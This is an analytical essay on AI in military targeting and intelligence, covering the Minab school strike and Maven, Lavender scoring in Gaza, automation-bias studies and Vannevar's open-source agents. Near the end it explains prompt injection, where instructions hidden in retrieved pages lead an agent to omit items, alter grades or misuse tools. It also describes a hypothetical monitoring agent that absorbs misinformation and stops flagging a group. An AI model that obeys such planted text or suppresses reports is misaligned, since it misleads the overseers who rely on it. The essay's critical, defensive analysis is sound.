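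In March, officials told The New York Times that investigators had examined whether AI models or other data programs were to blame, and that new technology was an unlikely cause. The sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blamed the people who gather intelligence and study satellite photographs. RUSI's researchers consider it almost certain that AI tools helped with tracking, modelling or weapon selection for this target, but they offer no direct evidence. Klare writes that the school ended up on an "AI-generated target list" but also calls AI's role unclear. The New York Times account of the preliminary findings mentions no such list.

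The evidence for a language model's involvement is weaker still. The New York Times reported that Claude worked with Maven to identify points of interest for intelligence officers but did not directly create targets. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* describes Claude as an add-on to Maven, whose data-fusion functions predate large language models.

The officials who spoke to the Los Angeles Times said some staff at Central Command had expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, though it is unclear why. Palantir responded that it is not responsible for the data in Maven or for spotting flaws in the intelligence, and that there is no indication that its software was the cause. Maven may have worked as the contract required while its users relied on a check that it did not perform. An officer who saw no warning could then assume that the software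 had checked the record and found nothing wrong.

According to Straight Arrow News, however, three sources told CNN that the targeting databases, MIDB and MARS, did contain warnings that some records were old and needed another review, and that senior commanders approved strikes anyway. Perhaps the warnings never appeared in Maven, so officers later in the process didn't see them. Engineers could fix that by passing each record's provenance along with the target. But if commanders saw the warnings and went ahead, they would be responsible for that decision, and better software might not have changed it.

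### Was there time to look?

The officials told the Los Angeles Times that the order for an overwhelming first assault left less time to finalise targets. Maven had already cut much of the work of preparing lists of proposed targets from hours to minutes. Two of CNN's sources said that commanders bypassed the warnings for "expediency". *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026) reports that analysts had updated mobile and high-threat sites first and left fixed ones largely unverified. That order of priority makes sense for finding targets, since launchers can move overnight, but it can miss changes in how a fixed building is used, such as its conversion into a school.

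A check may still have been possible despite the speed. Maven shortened the work of assembling lists and matching targets to the aims of the operation, which is separate from finding out what a building is used for. The record had also been wrong for about nine years, and the senators point out that the administration spent weeks planning the war.

A rough calculation suggests that analysts could have checked the targets. If one analyst needs two hours to review a target, 1,000 targets take 2,000 hours, or five eight-hour days for 50 analysts. The New York Times reports that DIA and NGA have dozens, even hundreds, of analysts at the combatant commands. These analysts had other work, and some targets would have needed new images. Even so, they could probably have finished the check in weeks, though not in the last day before the attack.

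Defense One argues that Maven allowed targeting to move faster than people could validate it. The author infers this from the fact that nobody caught the error. If CNN's sources are right, the commanders knew that some of the records were old and decided not to take the time to check them. After staff cuts, nobody from the civilian-protection teams reviewed the site either.

### Checks that could have caught it

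The simplest check is an age limit. The software blocks a target if the last observation of it is too old. Each record must therefore store the date someone last looked at the building separately from the date someone last edited the entry. Suppose one building in 200 changes its use each year. After ten years, about 50 buildings on a list of 1,000 will have changed. With a one-year limit, the number falls to about five.

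But in February, a strict limit would have forced commanders to start later or strike fewer targets. CNN reported that much of the intelligence behind the opening targets was more than ten years old. The limit would have blocked many of those targets until analysts had reviewed them. Commanders can dismiss a warning without delaying or dropping a strike, which makes the warning easy to ignore when they are in a hurry.

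Under existing procedure, intelligence officers should use NGA's imagery to update and verify a target when DIA's data is old, according to The New York Times. They need a recent satellite or drone pass, a clear view, an older image for comparison and an analyst with time to interpret the difference. Software can find a new wall, but the navy could have built it to improve security. The painted walls and the sports field were better evidence of a school.

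A computer can compare a target with the no-strike list in a fraction of a second, but the check works only if someone has entered the school on that list. It is unclear whether the Minab school was on a no-strike list. The 2019 note did not reach the target database and may not have reached the no-strike list either. The coordinates in the two databases may also differ by a few metres, so the software has to search an area around the target as well as the exact point.

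A search of public sources might have identified the school, since Reuters found that it had a website and had been online for years. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI* reports that Google Earth showed an outdoor play area as early as 2017. The person searching would have to know Persian, match the school's name to the coordinates and move the result onto a classified network. Public information can also be false, so a match should lead someone to look again rather than remove the target automatically. Comparisons with no-strike lists and public maps require little enough effort to run on every target. Analysts could then reserve new images for records that conflict with those sources or exceed the age limit.

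### Belgrade, 1999

Outdated records led to wrongful strikes long before the military had Maven. In 1999, during the Kosovo war, an American air strike on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade killed three Chinese citizens. The CIA had mistaken the building for the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency, an error that The New York Times attributes to outdated maps and poor tradecraft. Military planners assumed that the CIA had verified the site. CIA director George Tenet told Congress that year that database maintenance had suffered because his workforce was "spread thin".

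This supports the view that Minab was mainly a failure of intelligence work. In both cases, one agency supplied the target and others relied on its information, and the error could have happened without a computer choosing anything. The problem also persisted between the two cases. According to The Decoder, target data in Syria in the mid-2010s was sometimes 10 or 20 years old.

In Belgrade the CIA had the wrong building, while the building in Minab had once been part of the base but had since become a school. New satellite images would probably have helped more in Minab than in Belgrade, since an office building looks much the same from above whoever works there. An up-to-date list of embassy addresses would have been more useful to the planners in 1999.

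The Belgrade case is also little help in judging whether faster software makes such errors more frequent. If 5 per cent of records are wrong, a list of 100 targets contains about five errors and a list of 1,000 about fifty. The number of buildings hit by mistake therefore grows tenfold unless the number of people checking the targets grows too.

### If an agent had checked the record

Semafor argues that AI would be unlikely to make the mistake people made in Minab, because it can take in far more information. The argument has some merit, because an LLM-based agent can query additional sources when its data conflict, as Davidovic describes. It could have requested a recent image, searched the other databases and looked for a school near the coordinates. With access to the right tool, it might have found the analyst's note from 2019 in seconds. Palantir has since enabled Maven to re-review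 the underlying intelligence and flag inconsistencies, a person familiar with the matter told the Los Angeles Times. This person says it has already caught some anomalies, but there are no public figures on how many it misses or how often it raises a false alarm.

An agent's main obstacle would have been access to other sources. An agent connected only to the main target database would have received the same wrong entry as everyone else. It might then have described the school as an IRGC naval facility that appears on several target lists, which sounds better supported than a single database field. On a classified network without a link to the web, the agent could not have found the school's website.

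Finding the note would not have been enough either. An agent instructed to trust the official database over an analyst's remark could have followed the database and passed on the nomination without mentioning any doubt. An agent that raised an alarm at every sign of civilian use might have produced hundreds of alerts in the last days before the war, and hurried commanders could have bypassed those too. It would be safer to require the agent to show an officer both entries and the date of the last observation, and to keep the target off the strike list until that officer had resolved the conflict and signed the decision.

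## Lavender in Gaza: scores for people and brief human review

Lavender, an Israeli military program, deals with people, whereas the faulty record in Minab described a building. Intelligence officers who used Lavender in the Gaza war said that it rated almost every resident by how likely they were to be a militant, and that people with high ratings became potential targets for air strikes. The Israeli military denies having such a kill list.

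The first account was *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation by +972 Magazine and its sister publication, Local Call. It relies on six unnamed intelligence officers who served in the war and had first-hand experience of AI targeting.

### From phone data to a bombed house

The officers said that in earlier wars, the army bombed homes with civilians inside only when the target was a senior commander. Staff had to collect evidence of the target's rank, find his address and find out when he was home, which was feasible for a few dozen people. After the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023, the army extended these strikes to every member of Hamas's military wing. It had not routinely tracked junior members, so it used software to find them.

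Developers gave Lavender data about known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The program learned which characteristics these people shared and searched for those characteristics in surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. It then gave each person a rating from 1 to 100. A December 2024 Washington Post investigation, republished by the NZ Herald, lists some factors that could raise a rating: sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant, often changing address or phone number, or appearing in Hamas files. Neither investigation reports how much each factor counted.

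Officers set a threshold score, and everyone above it became a potential target. The list held about 37,000 people at its peak, most of them supposedly junior members. A senior officer whom +972 Magazine calls B. said the number changed constantly because it depended on where the army set the threshold.

About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand and found that Lavender had classified 90 per cent of them correctly. The army then allowed officers to adopt Lavender's results without looking at the underlying intelligence. For junior targets, B. said, he spent about 20 seconds checking that the person was a man, often by listening to a voice. Another program, "Where's Daddy?", alerted the army when a marked man entered his family's home. The air force could bomb the house after an estimate of civilian harm.

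Two of the officers said the army accepted 15 to 20 civilian deaths for each junior member. The estimates could be crude. One soldier told the Post that his unit assessed about 50 buildings by dividing the number of phones connected to a nearby tower by the number of residents in the district. A result of 25 per cent or less produced a green light, and the case could go to a commander. If 480 phones connect to the tower in a district of 2,000 people, the result is 24 per cent, which is green even if the phones' owners have 600 children without phones with them.

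### The military's answer

The Israeli military (IDF) statement that The Guardian published as *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024) calls Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources. It says the database is not a list of confirmed operatives whom forces may attack, and that the military does not use an AI system to predict whether someone is a terrorist. The statement says analysts must examine each target independently. An IDF page adds that operational commanders approve strikes and must assess each one individually.

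Some of this is compatible with what the officers said. A database can contain a score, and soldiers can skip a check that their orders require. The denial that any prediction takes place is harder to accept. In a 2023 lecture, the head of the data science centre at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, described a program that found "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants. According to +972 Magazine, he said the unit ranked the results and chose a threshold, but stressed that people made the final decisions. Three people familiar with the systems separately told the Post about Lavender's scores.

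Accounts of the review differ more. The Post reports that checking a recommendation from Lavender or Gospel, a related system that proposes buildings and other sites, took between three minutes and five hours. A footnote in *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites the Post's investigation and calls the seconds-only account "likely incorrect". But the investigation also supports much of that account. Before the war, analysts needed two pieces of human-derived intelligence to confirm a Lavender prediction, and when the war began they needed only one. One soldier said that poorly trained troops in the Gaza division sometimes attacked people without any confirmation, and another person said that at certain times the only check was that the target was male. The practice probably varied between units and from week to week, so 20 seconds may be accurate for some targets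 and far too low for others.

Nobody outside the military can settle this. IEMed (2025) noted that the IDF had still not given outsiders access to its systems, and RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* had made the same point a year earlier. The figures of 37,000 names, 90 per cent accuracy and 20 seconds all come from testimony. The claims that people were scored and that checks were loosened are better supported, because two news organisations reported them from their own interviews.

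The Post also reported that an internal audit found that some of the programs that read intercepted Arabic missed important slang. Hamas members often used *batikh*, the word for watermelon, to mean a bomb, and the software could not distinguish a coded conversation from one about fruit. Unit 8200 had meanwhile cut its number of Arabic specialists. According to a report by the International Institute for Strategic Studies, described in Zeteo's *Big Tech Is Powering Israel's AI War Machine*, Israel has since empowered the unit to build its own AI capabilities. A language model trained on intercepted calls might handle *batikh* better because it uses the surrounding sentences. It could also give a plausible but wrong reading of a conversation when no Arabic speaker is free to check it.

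### Why a score is a weak reason for a strike

Human Rights Watch (2024) concluded that four digital tools the Israeli military used in Gaza, including Lavender, relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. A source who worked with Lavender's data science team said the developers used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry and civil defence workers in the training data. A program trained this way learns to treat a rescue worker's pattern of calls as a sign of militancy, and it will give high ratings to other people with the same pattern, including some who have never worked for Hamas.

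The hand check of several hundred names might not have exposed this fault. If the checkers used the same loose definition, they would have counted a civil defence worker as a correct result. It is also unclear what they were checking, because +972 Magazine describes the 90 per cent first as accuracy in identifying affiliation with Hamas and later as accuracy in identifying membership of its military wing. Hamas governed Gaza and employed police officers and clerks, so many more people would meet the first description than the second.

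Taken at face value, an error rate of 10 per cent means 3,700 wrong names on a list of 37,000. If staff checked a sample of 300 names and found 270 correct, the true error rate could plausibly be between 7 and 13 per cent, or about 2,500 to 5,000 people. These figures count wrongly listed people rather than deaths, because nobody has published how many of them the army attacked.

The threshold matters more than the sample size. In an invented example, 1,000 people score above 90, and 900 of them are militants. Another 2,000 score between 80 and 90, and 1,200 of those are militants. A threshold of 90 produces a list that is 90 per cent correct. Lowering it to 80 triples the length of the list but raises the number of wrong names from 100 to 900, and accuracy falls to 70 per cent. An officer who still relies on a check made at the threshold of 90 will believe that 90 per cent of the names are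 right.

B. said that on days without enough targets, the army lowered the threshold for attack, and Lavender's output then began to include police officers and civil defence staff. The threshold therefore depended partly on how many targets commanders wanted that day, which has no bearing on whether a particular man is a militant.

A high score also shows only that a person's data resembles a militant's, and the reason can be innocent. The officers said that Lavender sometimes marked militants' relatives, people who had the same name and nickname as a militant, and people using a phone that had once belonged to one. War makes such mistakes more likely, because displaced people change addresses and families lose phones or pass them on. If the program learned before the war to treat frequent moves as suspicious, it would have rated many displaced civilians higher once the bombing began.

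The legal test is different from Lavender's. According to the military's own statement, a lawful human target is a member of an organised armed group or someone taking a direct part in hostilities. A score of 90 may be a good reason to investigate a man, but it doesn't show which group he belongs to, what he does there or whether he left it years ago.

B. defended the program by saying that everyone in his unit had lost people on 7 October, and that he trusted a statistical method more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Grief and anger can distort an analyst's judgment of a single case. But people had also chosen the training examples, the threshold and the number of acceptable civilian deaths, and any anger that influenced those choices would have affected every name on the list.

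### How often do people follow wrong advice?

Whether a reviewer can catch such errors depends partly on automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested this tendency in 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants learned to tell friendly from enemy aircraft by details of the wings and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they had 7 or 10 seconds in each of ten test rounds to judge an aircraft whose features the researchers had partly or completely hidden.

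In most rounds, participants then received advice and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice supposedly came from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether that adviser had been tested extensively or was still in training, and whether the advice was correct. Participants changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice.

The estimated chance of people changing an answer after AI advice was 20 per cent among those with the least knowledge of and experience with AI, 25 per cent among those with some background, and 16 per cent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI, and that they come to understand its limits as they learn more.

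The experiment shows who defers to a machine, but it is weaker evidence of how often deference leads to mistakes, because these figures include changes towards right answers as well as wrong ones. Participants also averaged only 2.65 correct answers in the five practice rounds, when guessing would have produced 2.5, and people who do little better than chance have good reason to listen to a well-tested adviser.

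In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the earlier study. In the easier rounds with AI advice, where the visible features were enough to identify the aircraft, the cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9 per cent of cases and the public in 9.0 per cent. These percentages include rounds in which the advice was correct. When the advice was wrong, the paper's statistical model estimates that the cadets switched to a wrong answer in 8 per cent of cases and the public in 18 per cent.

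So even the cadets, with the evidence in front of them, followed about one wrong recommendation in twelve. The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of cases, but this figure is doubtful. The number of cases is close to the total number of easier rounds with AI advice, so it seems to include rounds in which people had already answered correctly and had nothing to change.

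Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that the results suggest training could reduce automation bias, but that the cadets' training is probably not typical of today's military. The cadets may have had other advantages. They got 77 per cent of the practice rounds right, compared with 52 per cent for the public, and they took the test three years later, when AI tools were more familiar. The analysis adjusts for practice scores and knowledge of AI, but not for every other difference between the groups.

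The cadets changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of rounds when the adviser had supposedly been tested extensively, and in 4.6 per cent when it was still in training. This is sensible, but it means that a good test result also makes people less likely to object. Kahn and colleagues cite an earlier review which found that people make more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate machines than with machines of varying accuracy. B. described the same change in his unit's use of Lavender, where officers at first checked the machine for errors and after a while relied on it.

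Neither experiment used a language model. The adviser only identified the aircraft, whereas an LLM-based agent could add a paragraph of reasons. Those reasons might help a reviewer notice a weak argument. But drawing on other research, Kahn and colleagues warn that simplistic or mentally demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. The same research supports designs that make users verify the output themselves.

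### The Patriot accidents of 2003

Wrong answers in the experiments had no real consequences. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, crews of Patriot air-defence batteries faced a similar task with live missiles and shot down friendly aircraft in two separate accidents, killing three people. The Patriot's software helps to distinguish friendly aircraft from enemy aircraft and incoming missiles. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the accidents partly to failures in its automated tracking and identification. The accidents began with an error in this decision aid, and an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings made it easier for the error to lead to a launch.

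A false label of this kind can also make the crew believe it has too little time to check the label. An aircraft flying at 250 metres a second would take two minutes to reach a battery 30 kilometres away, while a missile flying at 900 metres a second would take 33 seconds. If the screen shows a missile, the crew believes it has half a minute to save itself, and calling another unit to ask about friendly aircraft seems too slow.

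Operators can also cause deaths by distrusting a system that is right. The cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. Telling operators to be more sceptical would therefore not have helped the Vincennes crew. The Patriot crews needed a second source of information they could check within seconds, such as a reliable signal from the aircraft itself.

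The officers who reviewed Lavender's names faced no incoming missile, and a man the program marked would usually still have been in Gaza the next day. The hurry came from commanders who, B. said, shouted at the officers to bring them more targets. Another officer defended the short checks by saying that a junior militant was not worth an analyst's time in a war. This argument would make some sense if an error only wasted a bomb, but each strike may also kill a wrongly identified man and 15 or 20 people around him.

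### What 72 seconds allows

If 20 people handle 1,000 recommendations an hour, as in the claims about Maven, they have 72 seconds for each one. This assumes that nobody consults a colleague or spends longer on a difficult case. If one case in ten takes ten minutes, those cases use 60,000 of the 72,000 seconds that 20 people have in an hour, leaving about 13 seconds for each of the others.

In 72 seconds, a reviewer can read a name, look at a photograph and confirm that the fields are complete. The reviewer would need much longer to listen to a few intercepted calls, find out who uses the phone now and ask an Arabic speaker about an odd word. To give every case ten minutes, the unit would need 167 reviewers instead of 20, or it would have to cut recommendations to 120 an hour.

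Reviewing 37,000 names at 20 seconds each takes about 206 hours, which ten people could finish in three working days. At an hour each, it takes 37,000 hours. The Post reports that about 300 soldiers staffed the military's target centre early in the war. Working eight hours a day on nothing else, they would have needed a little over two weeks. They had other work, including Gospel's recommendations, so a proper review of each name would have taken weeks or months. That might have slowed the bombing but would not have made it impossible.

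### When review can work

Human review could have caught many of the mistakes that the officers described if the analyst had several hours, fluent Arabic and access to the original recordings. A reviewer also needs evidence that did not go into the score. If a man is rated highly because he belongs to a certain WhatsApp group, looking up the group's member list only confirms that the program read the list correctly. A recent report from an informant or a conversation in which the man describes his job would be a better test. The old requirement for two pieces of human-derived intelligence provided this kind of check, as long as the two did not come from the same person.

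The check for a male voice was independent of the score, but it tested only whether the target was a man, not whether he was a militant. The reviewer would stop the strike if a militant had given his phone to his wife, but would approve it if he had given it to his son or brother, which B. called a common error. The check also could not reveal that a man was a policeman or a militant's cousin.

Senior commanders need to know where a recommendation came from. According to the Post, an analyst could click through to the information behind a prediction, but reports to senior commanders did not show whether a finding came from an algorithm or a human source. One former official doubted that even the people who prepared the reports knew. Without that information, a commander cannot decide which findings deserve a second look, and signing the order adds little scrutiny.

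Reviewers must also be free to reject names. The officers told +972 Magazine that the army essentially asked them to treat Lavender's decision as an order, and an analyst who rejected many names would have left commanders short of targets. An army can check whether its reviewers exercise judgment by measuring how often they reject names. If a hand check has found that one name in ten is wrong and the reviewers reject one in a thousand, they are missing almost all the errors. Supervisors could also slip the records of known civilians into the queue, with safeguards to prevent a strike, and count how many the reviewers approve.

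## Agents that read social media and news: Talisman Sabre 2025 and planted information

Agents that read news sites and social media rely on material that anyone can write, including the enemy, whereas Lavender worked from surveillance data that few outsiders could alter. Vannevar Labs, an American company that makes such agents, has described how military staff used them at Talisman Sabre 2025, an exercise that Australia and the United States hold every two years. The Australian Department of Defence (2025) counted more than 40,000 personnel from 19 nations at the July exercise.

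### The company's claims and the outside evidence

Vannevar Labs says Talisman Sabre 2025 was the first Talisman Sabre at which staff used AI agents. The company says more than a dozen of its AI products supported daily operations, and its agents analysed shipping traffic, vessel ownership and foreign media. No outside account of the results appears to be public, so the claims about how well the agents worked come only from the company that sells them.

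Other sources confirm part of the setting. The company names two groups of users, the Multinational Information Operations Centre and PMW 120, a US Navy office for information warfare. The Australian Department of Defence describes the centre as the first of its kind, with more than 80 people from 12 nations. The U.S. Navy's *PMW120 Overview Tearsheet* (2026) gives the office's mission as "We create and break kill webs". A kill web is a kill chain in network form, in which any of several sensors can pass a target to any of several weapons. The company does not claim that its output reached a weapon during the exercise.

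DefenseScoop's *Marines use generative AI tech during long deployment to the Pacific* also provides independent evidence that troops use the company's software to follow the press. Captain Kristin Enzenauer said a Vannevar tool filtered foreign media for mentions of her unit during a 2024 deployment. The unit presented summaries to its commanders about every two weeks. Enzenauer did not say how often the summaries were wrong.

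### From a raw item to a warning

In an invented example, a fisherman posts a photograph of a survey ship near the exercise area, with a caption in Indonesian. The post must go through several steps before it becomes a warning to a naval staff.

The first is collection, which requires someone to choose the platforms, languages and search terms. According to *Two Minutes Instead of Days*, an Inside Unmanned Systems report on a 2026 company demonstration, Vannevar's software retrieves hard-to-reach public and commercial data and controls what the websites can learn about who is looking. Some military users will also have a more direct source. In a press release quoted by DefenseScoop (2025), the Pentagon promises personnel "real‑time global insights from the X platform".

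A language model can translate the caption in seconds, but Indonesian verbs have no tense, so it may be unclear whether the ship is there now or was there last week. The model has to choose a tense in English, and an officer who reads only the translation won't know that it did.

The agent then needs to work out where a photograph was taken. Platforms usually remove the photograph's metadata, including the coordinates. *Is AI Ready to Help Win Wars?* (Hollan and Hummel, 2024) describes semi-automated software for locating such images, developed with sponsorship from two American research agencies. A coastline or lighthouse in the background can be enough to identify the place. A photograph taken on the open sea may show no landmarks, in which case the agent has only the caption.

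Next, the agent matches the ship in the picture to a particular vessel. Large ships broadcast their identity and position by radio through the Automatic Identification System (AIS). Owners can rename a ship or register it under another flag, but its International Maritime Organization number normally stays with the hull. The agent may then be able to trace the owner through company registers. Vannevar Labs says its agents detected suspicious traffic patterns before the exercise, which triggered further steps to verify the vessels' identities and trace their owners. It does not give the number of ships or wrong matches. An ownership record shows who profits from a ship, but it is weak evidence of what the crew is doing on a given day.

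An analyst would then grade the report. NATO forces commonly use a letter from A to F for the source's reliability and a number from 1 to 6 for the information's credibility. An unknown fisherman gets an F, which means the analyst can't judge his reliability. His report might still get a 2 if it fits with other information. The grades are separate because even a trusted source can repeat a rumour. If an agent merges them into "70 per cent confidence", the officer can't tell whether the doubt concerns the fisherman or what he reported. Vannevar Labs says that verification and military tradecraft guide its models' output, but it does not explain how its agents grade a source.

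The last step is a cue, a request for a sensor to look at a particular place. Satellite companies call it tipping and cueing when one sensor's detection directs another. Vantor's *Maritime Security* (2025) advertises an automated version for tracking ships, and an executive told DefenseScoop that the resulting intelligence can go directly into operational workflows. The fisherman's post can be the tip that sends a patrol aircraft to photograph the ship.

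A cue can also direct an agent to more text. Vannevar Labs says that its agents found mentions of specific units in public sources. Those mentions prompted a closer search of illicit forums, where people were tracking American and allied aircraft and carriers.

### Four correct predictions

The company's strongest claim is that its agents "accurately predicted four scenarios that materialized during the exercise". The company says the agents modelled a set of scenarios near sensitive training areas before the exercise and estimated how likely each was. It does not say what the four scenarios were, how many others the agents modelled or what probabilities they estimated.

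Some predictions would have been easy. KUOW's *A military exercise drawing together 19 nations and 35,000 forces begins* reports that Chinese surveillance ships had monitored the previous four Talisman Sabre exercises and that Australia expected them again. If one of the four scenarios was the arrival of such a ship, anyone who had read the news could have predicted it as well as the agents did.

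A fair test would count every scenario. The Brier score, a standard measure for forecasts, is the average squared difference between each probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). Lower scores are better. Suppose the agents modelled 20 scenarios and four of them happened. If they had given every scenario a 20 per cent chance, their score would be 0.16. If they had given 90 per cent to the four that happened and 5 per cent to the others, it would be 0.004. Only the second set of forecasts would help someone decide which scenario to prepare for, but a company could advertise four correct predictions in either case.

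Claims about public opinion are even harder to check, because no direct observation can confirm them in the way that an aircraft can confirm a ship's reported position. Vannevar Labs says that its agents found a narrative that the exercise was a way to coerce Southeast Asian countries into taking part, and that a model helped to write messages about one partner's humanitarian mission in response. An unnamed officer praises the tools for informing recommendations on communications, so someone apparently used the results. But in the AI Now Institute's *Generative AI is learning to spy for the US military*, the safety auditor Heidy Khlaaf calls sentiment analysis "a highly subjective metric" that people would also struggle to assess from media alone.

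### A reason to look and a reason to strike

A doubtful post can be a good reason to send a drone to look. Suppose an agent finds 20 posts about missile launchers at 20 different places, and each has a 10 per cent chance of being right. A drone that needs ten minutes for each place would take 200 minutes to check them all and would find about two launchers. An army that attacked all 20 places would hit about 18 that had no launcher.

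The camera can then provide further evidence. Suppose its software recognises 90 per cent of launchers and wrongly reports one at 2 per cent of places that have none. If it reports a launcher at one of these places, the probability rises from 10 per cent to 0.09 ÷ (0.09 + 0.018), or about 83 per cent. That is a good reason to keep watching, but roughly one such report in six would still be false. The calculation also assumes that the camera's mistakes are unrelated to the post. An enemy could make them related by writing a false post and placing a decoy at the same spot.

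gCaptain's *Sanctions, Seizures and the Limits of Maritime Visibility* argues that governments needed far more evidence than a satellite ping or an AIS alert for recent seizures of oil tankers. A strike should require at least as much proof, because nobody can undo it, while a court can return a wrongly seized ship.

In a 2026 demonstration, Vannevar showed work closer to a strike than the work it described from the exercise. The scenario was a fictional evacuation of the American embassy in Lebanon. A targeting agent used public and commercial data, including phone locations from advertising exchanges, to produce names, possible locations and selectors, which are identifiers such as phone numbers. The presenter called the package roughly 60 percent complete and stressed that it should add to classified intelligence, not replace it.

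That figure measures the package's completeness, not its accuracy. Advertising data also locates a phone rather than its owner, a difference that misled Lavender's users too. The presenter saw an advantage in the package being unclassified, because the Americans could share it with partner forces. But those partners may lack the classified sources needed to complete it, and they could treat leads as targets.

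### How open sources mislead an agent

Many errors are unintentional. The fisherman may mistake a survey ship for a warship, or post last year's photograph because it is sharper. If his followers repeat it, this can lead to circular reporting. Hollan and Hummel warn that more data can also mean more false alarms, which people have to recognise and discard. They propose software that learns what is normal for a place and shows analysts only the exceptions. That would save time, but the software might classify a real survey ship in a busy strait as normal and not show it to analysts.

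Fabricated information is worse because whoever plants it knows what the reader is looking for. *Anchoring Intelligence* (Krohley, 2025) describes how AI agents can run thousands of invented accounts with coherent posting histories and make synthetic satellite images of deployments that never happened. If ten of these accounts report the same launcher from different streets, they look like ten witnesses. The essay does not measure how much of this material military systems take in, so it is better evidence that the threat exists than of its size.

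An AIS receiver records the ship position given in a message, even if it is false. Software can catch impossible movements, such as a cargo ship that appears to travel 200 nautical miles in an hour. A false track at a normal speed would pass that test, so somebody would need radar or an image to disprove it.

A few false posts can help the enemy without provoking a strike, for example by sending the only available drone to an empty harbour for an hour. Planted information can also make an agent overlook a threat. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere et al., 2025) describes a hypothetical intelligence agency whose chat-monitoring agent absorbs misinformation, classifies a certain group as harmless and stops flagging its conversations. The case shows why reviewers should sample the items an agent discards as well as those it reports.

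False text can also reach an agent through its language model. BISI's *AI-Driven Information Warfare* reports that by March 2025, 33 per cent of responses from major chatbots contained narratives from the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites. The figure depends heavily on the testers' questions, so it does not mean that a third of all chatbot answers contained these narratives, and the test did not concern military agents. Vannevar uses models from outside AI laboratories, according to Inside Unmanned Systems. Blocking a website in Vannevar's collection system would therefore not remove anything a model had already learned from that site.

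An agent may follow instructions hidden in the web pages it retrieves, because a language model receives those pages and its user's request as one stream of text. Developers train models to treat the pages as material to analyse, but nothing in the model strictly enforces this distinction. A false post adds one wrong item to a report, while a hidden instruction could make the agent leave out other items, change their grades or use a tool for a purpose nobody requested.

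Vannevar Labs does not publish how often its agents follow planted instructions. Even a low rate would matter for an agent that reads all day. If it reads ten planted instructions and has a 5 per cent chance of following each, the chance that it follows at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent. An attacker who can keep trying will do better than this, because later attempts can build on what worked before.

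### Citizens' reports in Ukraine

In Ukraine, citizens send reports to the armed forces deliberately, so nobody has to search for them. In 2022 the government launched eVorog ("e-enemy"), a chatbot for reporting Russian troops and equipment. Users identify themselves through Diia, the government's app for official documents. Volunteers developed an app, ePPO, for reporting drones and missiles. The user points the phone towards one and presses a button, and the app sends the phone's position and direction to the air defences.

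One such report gives a line on the map, and a report from another place gives a second line that crosses the first at the drone's estimated position. If a user five kilometres away points the phone ten degrees off, the line misses the drone by almost 900 metres. A drone flying at 180 kilometres an hour also moves a kilometre every 20 seconds. Radar operators and gun crews can therefore use the reports to decide where to look, but the reports are too imprecise for aiming a weapon.

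The identity check makes it harder to invent large numbers of witnesses, and staff can compare a person's new report with earlier ones. It does not protect against honest mistakes or someone else using the person's phone.

Other Ukrainian work with open sources is slower. Hollan and Hummel mention the company Molfar, which identified a missile factory near Moscow as a source of weapons that Russia used against Ukraine. Investigators have time to check their sources in such a case because a factory doesn't move, whereas a drone warning is useless after a few minutes.

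### Generative AI in Chinese military intelligence

The People's Liberation Army (PLA) gets open-source intelligence from private companies, state firms and universities. *Private Eyes* (Haver, 2023) described this before most of these suppliers had language models to offer. *Artificial Eyes* (Haver, 2025), a report for the security company Recorded Future, concludes that the PLA has since "likely" bought generative AI for intelligence work. Its evidence comes from patents, tenders, military articles and companies' own statements.

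Haver found three likely purchases or attempted purchases by the PLA or the Chinese defence industry, and 15 more that were plausible but unconfirmed. In April 2025, for example, one buyer wanted a service to collect and translate news and social media, with a large model to answer questions and write reports. Another tender was for a system to detect early signs of infectious disease in online data. By late May 2025, procurement documents contained more than 150 references to the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, though that count includes some documents more than once.

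The most ambitious design is in a patent from a research institute of Norinco, a state-owned arms maker. The institute proposes training a military language model on five kinds of intelligence, from open sources to spies' reports. Military specialists would check part of the training data, and the model would get new information from a separate collection of current intelligence. Under one template, reports would include data sources, timestamps and geographic tags, which would preserve some record of where the information came from. The patent does not show that anyone has built the system.

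The Chinese evidence has the same weakness as Vannevar's account. The company TRS claims to have supplied an open-source intelligence model to several defence departments and two military universities, and it has since built on DeepSeek's models. Haver did not test the technical claims and notes that companies have an incentive to exaggerate. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines thousands of the PLA's requests for proposals from 2023 and 2024. According to CSET, which published the study, some requests sought systems that use open-source data for strategic decisions, and others sought support for targeting. The requests show what the PLA wants to buy, which may differ from what it uses.

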